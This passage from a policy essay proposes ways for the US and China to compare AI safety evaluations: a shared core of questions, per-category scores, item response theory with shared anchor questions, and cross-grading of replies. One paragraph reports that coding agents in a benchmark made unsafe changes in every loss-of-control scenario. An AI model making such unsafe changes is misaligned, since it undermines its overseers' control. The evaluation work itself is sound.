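Every country could add the same few hundred questions on subjects such as fraud, data theft and hijacked agents to its own test, and report those results separately. The countries would need to agree on translations and marking, use the same agent software and filters, and replace questions regularly.

Deciding who keeps the questions is harder. Developers mustn't see them, but each government has to be able to inspect them. NIST is launching a "sequestered testbed", a closed environment where researchers can run evaluations. This approach could suit a common core of questions, but the Chinese government would have little reason to trust a testbed under American control.

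China would also need a partner that runs tests. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) found that China's counterpart to the foreign institutes mainly represented the country abroad and, at the time, didn't appear to be set up to test models independently. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology already tests models for attack code, so it might be a more practical choice.

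The easiest remedy is to publish a separate score for each category of harm, which requires no international agreement. For the invented models, readers would see that A passes 98%, 96% and 70% of tests in the three categories, and B passes 86%, 94% and 95%. They could then apply their own weights or set a minimum for each category. If the minimum were 90%, A would fail in the third category and B in the first.

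Comparing countries category by category requires categories with the same boundaries in each country and enough questions in each to support a separate score. In *Boiling the Frog*, GPT-5.3 Codex and GLM 5.1 made unsafe changes in about a fifth of all cases but in every scenario on the European Code's loss-of-control risk, a failure that is not visible in the overall rate. But the set has only 30 scenarios for three of the Code's risks, or about ten for each, and ten failures in ten attempts are consistent with a true failure rate of about 70%.

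**Item response theory with shared anchor questions.** This method comes from educational testing. It estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question together, so that a score on a hard test can be compared with a score on an easy one. CAISI uses its simplest form to combine capability results. The probability that model *i* solves task *j* is:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

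Here θᵢ is the model's ability and δⱼ is the task's difficulty. When the two are equal, the model has a 50% chance of solving the task. CAISI converts the results to a scale on which each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro has 800 points and GPT-5.5 has 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds on the same task are about 14 times as high. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

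Two countries could score their models on one scale, even with mostly different questions, if their tests shared some questions, called anchors. Suppose a Chinese model passes 80% of China's own questions, an American model passes 60% of America's, and each passes 50% of the anchors. The equal anchor scores show that the models are equally able, so the American questions were harder.

The calculation depends on several conditions:

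- An anchor must measure the same thing in both countries. A question about Taiwan can't do so if the graders want opposite answers, and neither can a badly translated question about fraud.
- The anchors must be neither too easy nor too hard. Questions that every model passes, like many of the maths problems in CAISI's suite, barely distinguish between models.
- Developers must not have trained on them. If a Chinese developer had, its model would look too able, and China's other questions would look harder than they are.
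- One kind of ability must explain the results. Model A is better on politics and model B on dangerous capability, so a single number would misrepresent both, and each category would need its own scale.

These conditions are easier to meet for capability than for safety as a whole. The method also treats every failure alike, so it can put two tests on one scale without showing which model could do more damage.

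Two countries could grade each other's model replies as well as their own. Because graders in both countries would see the same text, this would separate differences in how the models behave from differences in how people judge the replies.

For example, an American grader might pass 940 of 1,000 replies and a Chinese grader 880, with 860 passing both. The graders agree on 900 replies (860 passes and 40 failures), but two graders who pass that many would agree on about 83% by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is therefore only about 0.4. The 100 disputed replies are the most useful ones to examine. If nearly all of them concern politics, each country could accept the other's marks on fraud and privacy and report the political results separately.

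The exchange would need complete replies as well as scores, and the graders shouldn't know which country a model comes from. Each side would also have to show the other its detailed marking rules, which companies and governments often keep private. Each side would have to withhold replies that contain working instructions for a weapon. For those, the two governments could still exchange marking rules and compare their graders on harmless stand-in tasks, though a grader who marks the stand-in tasks reliably might still misjudge the dangerous replies.
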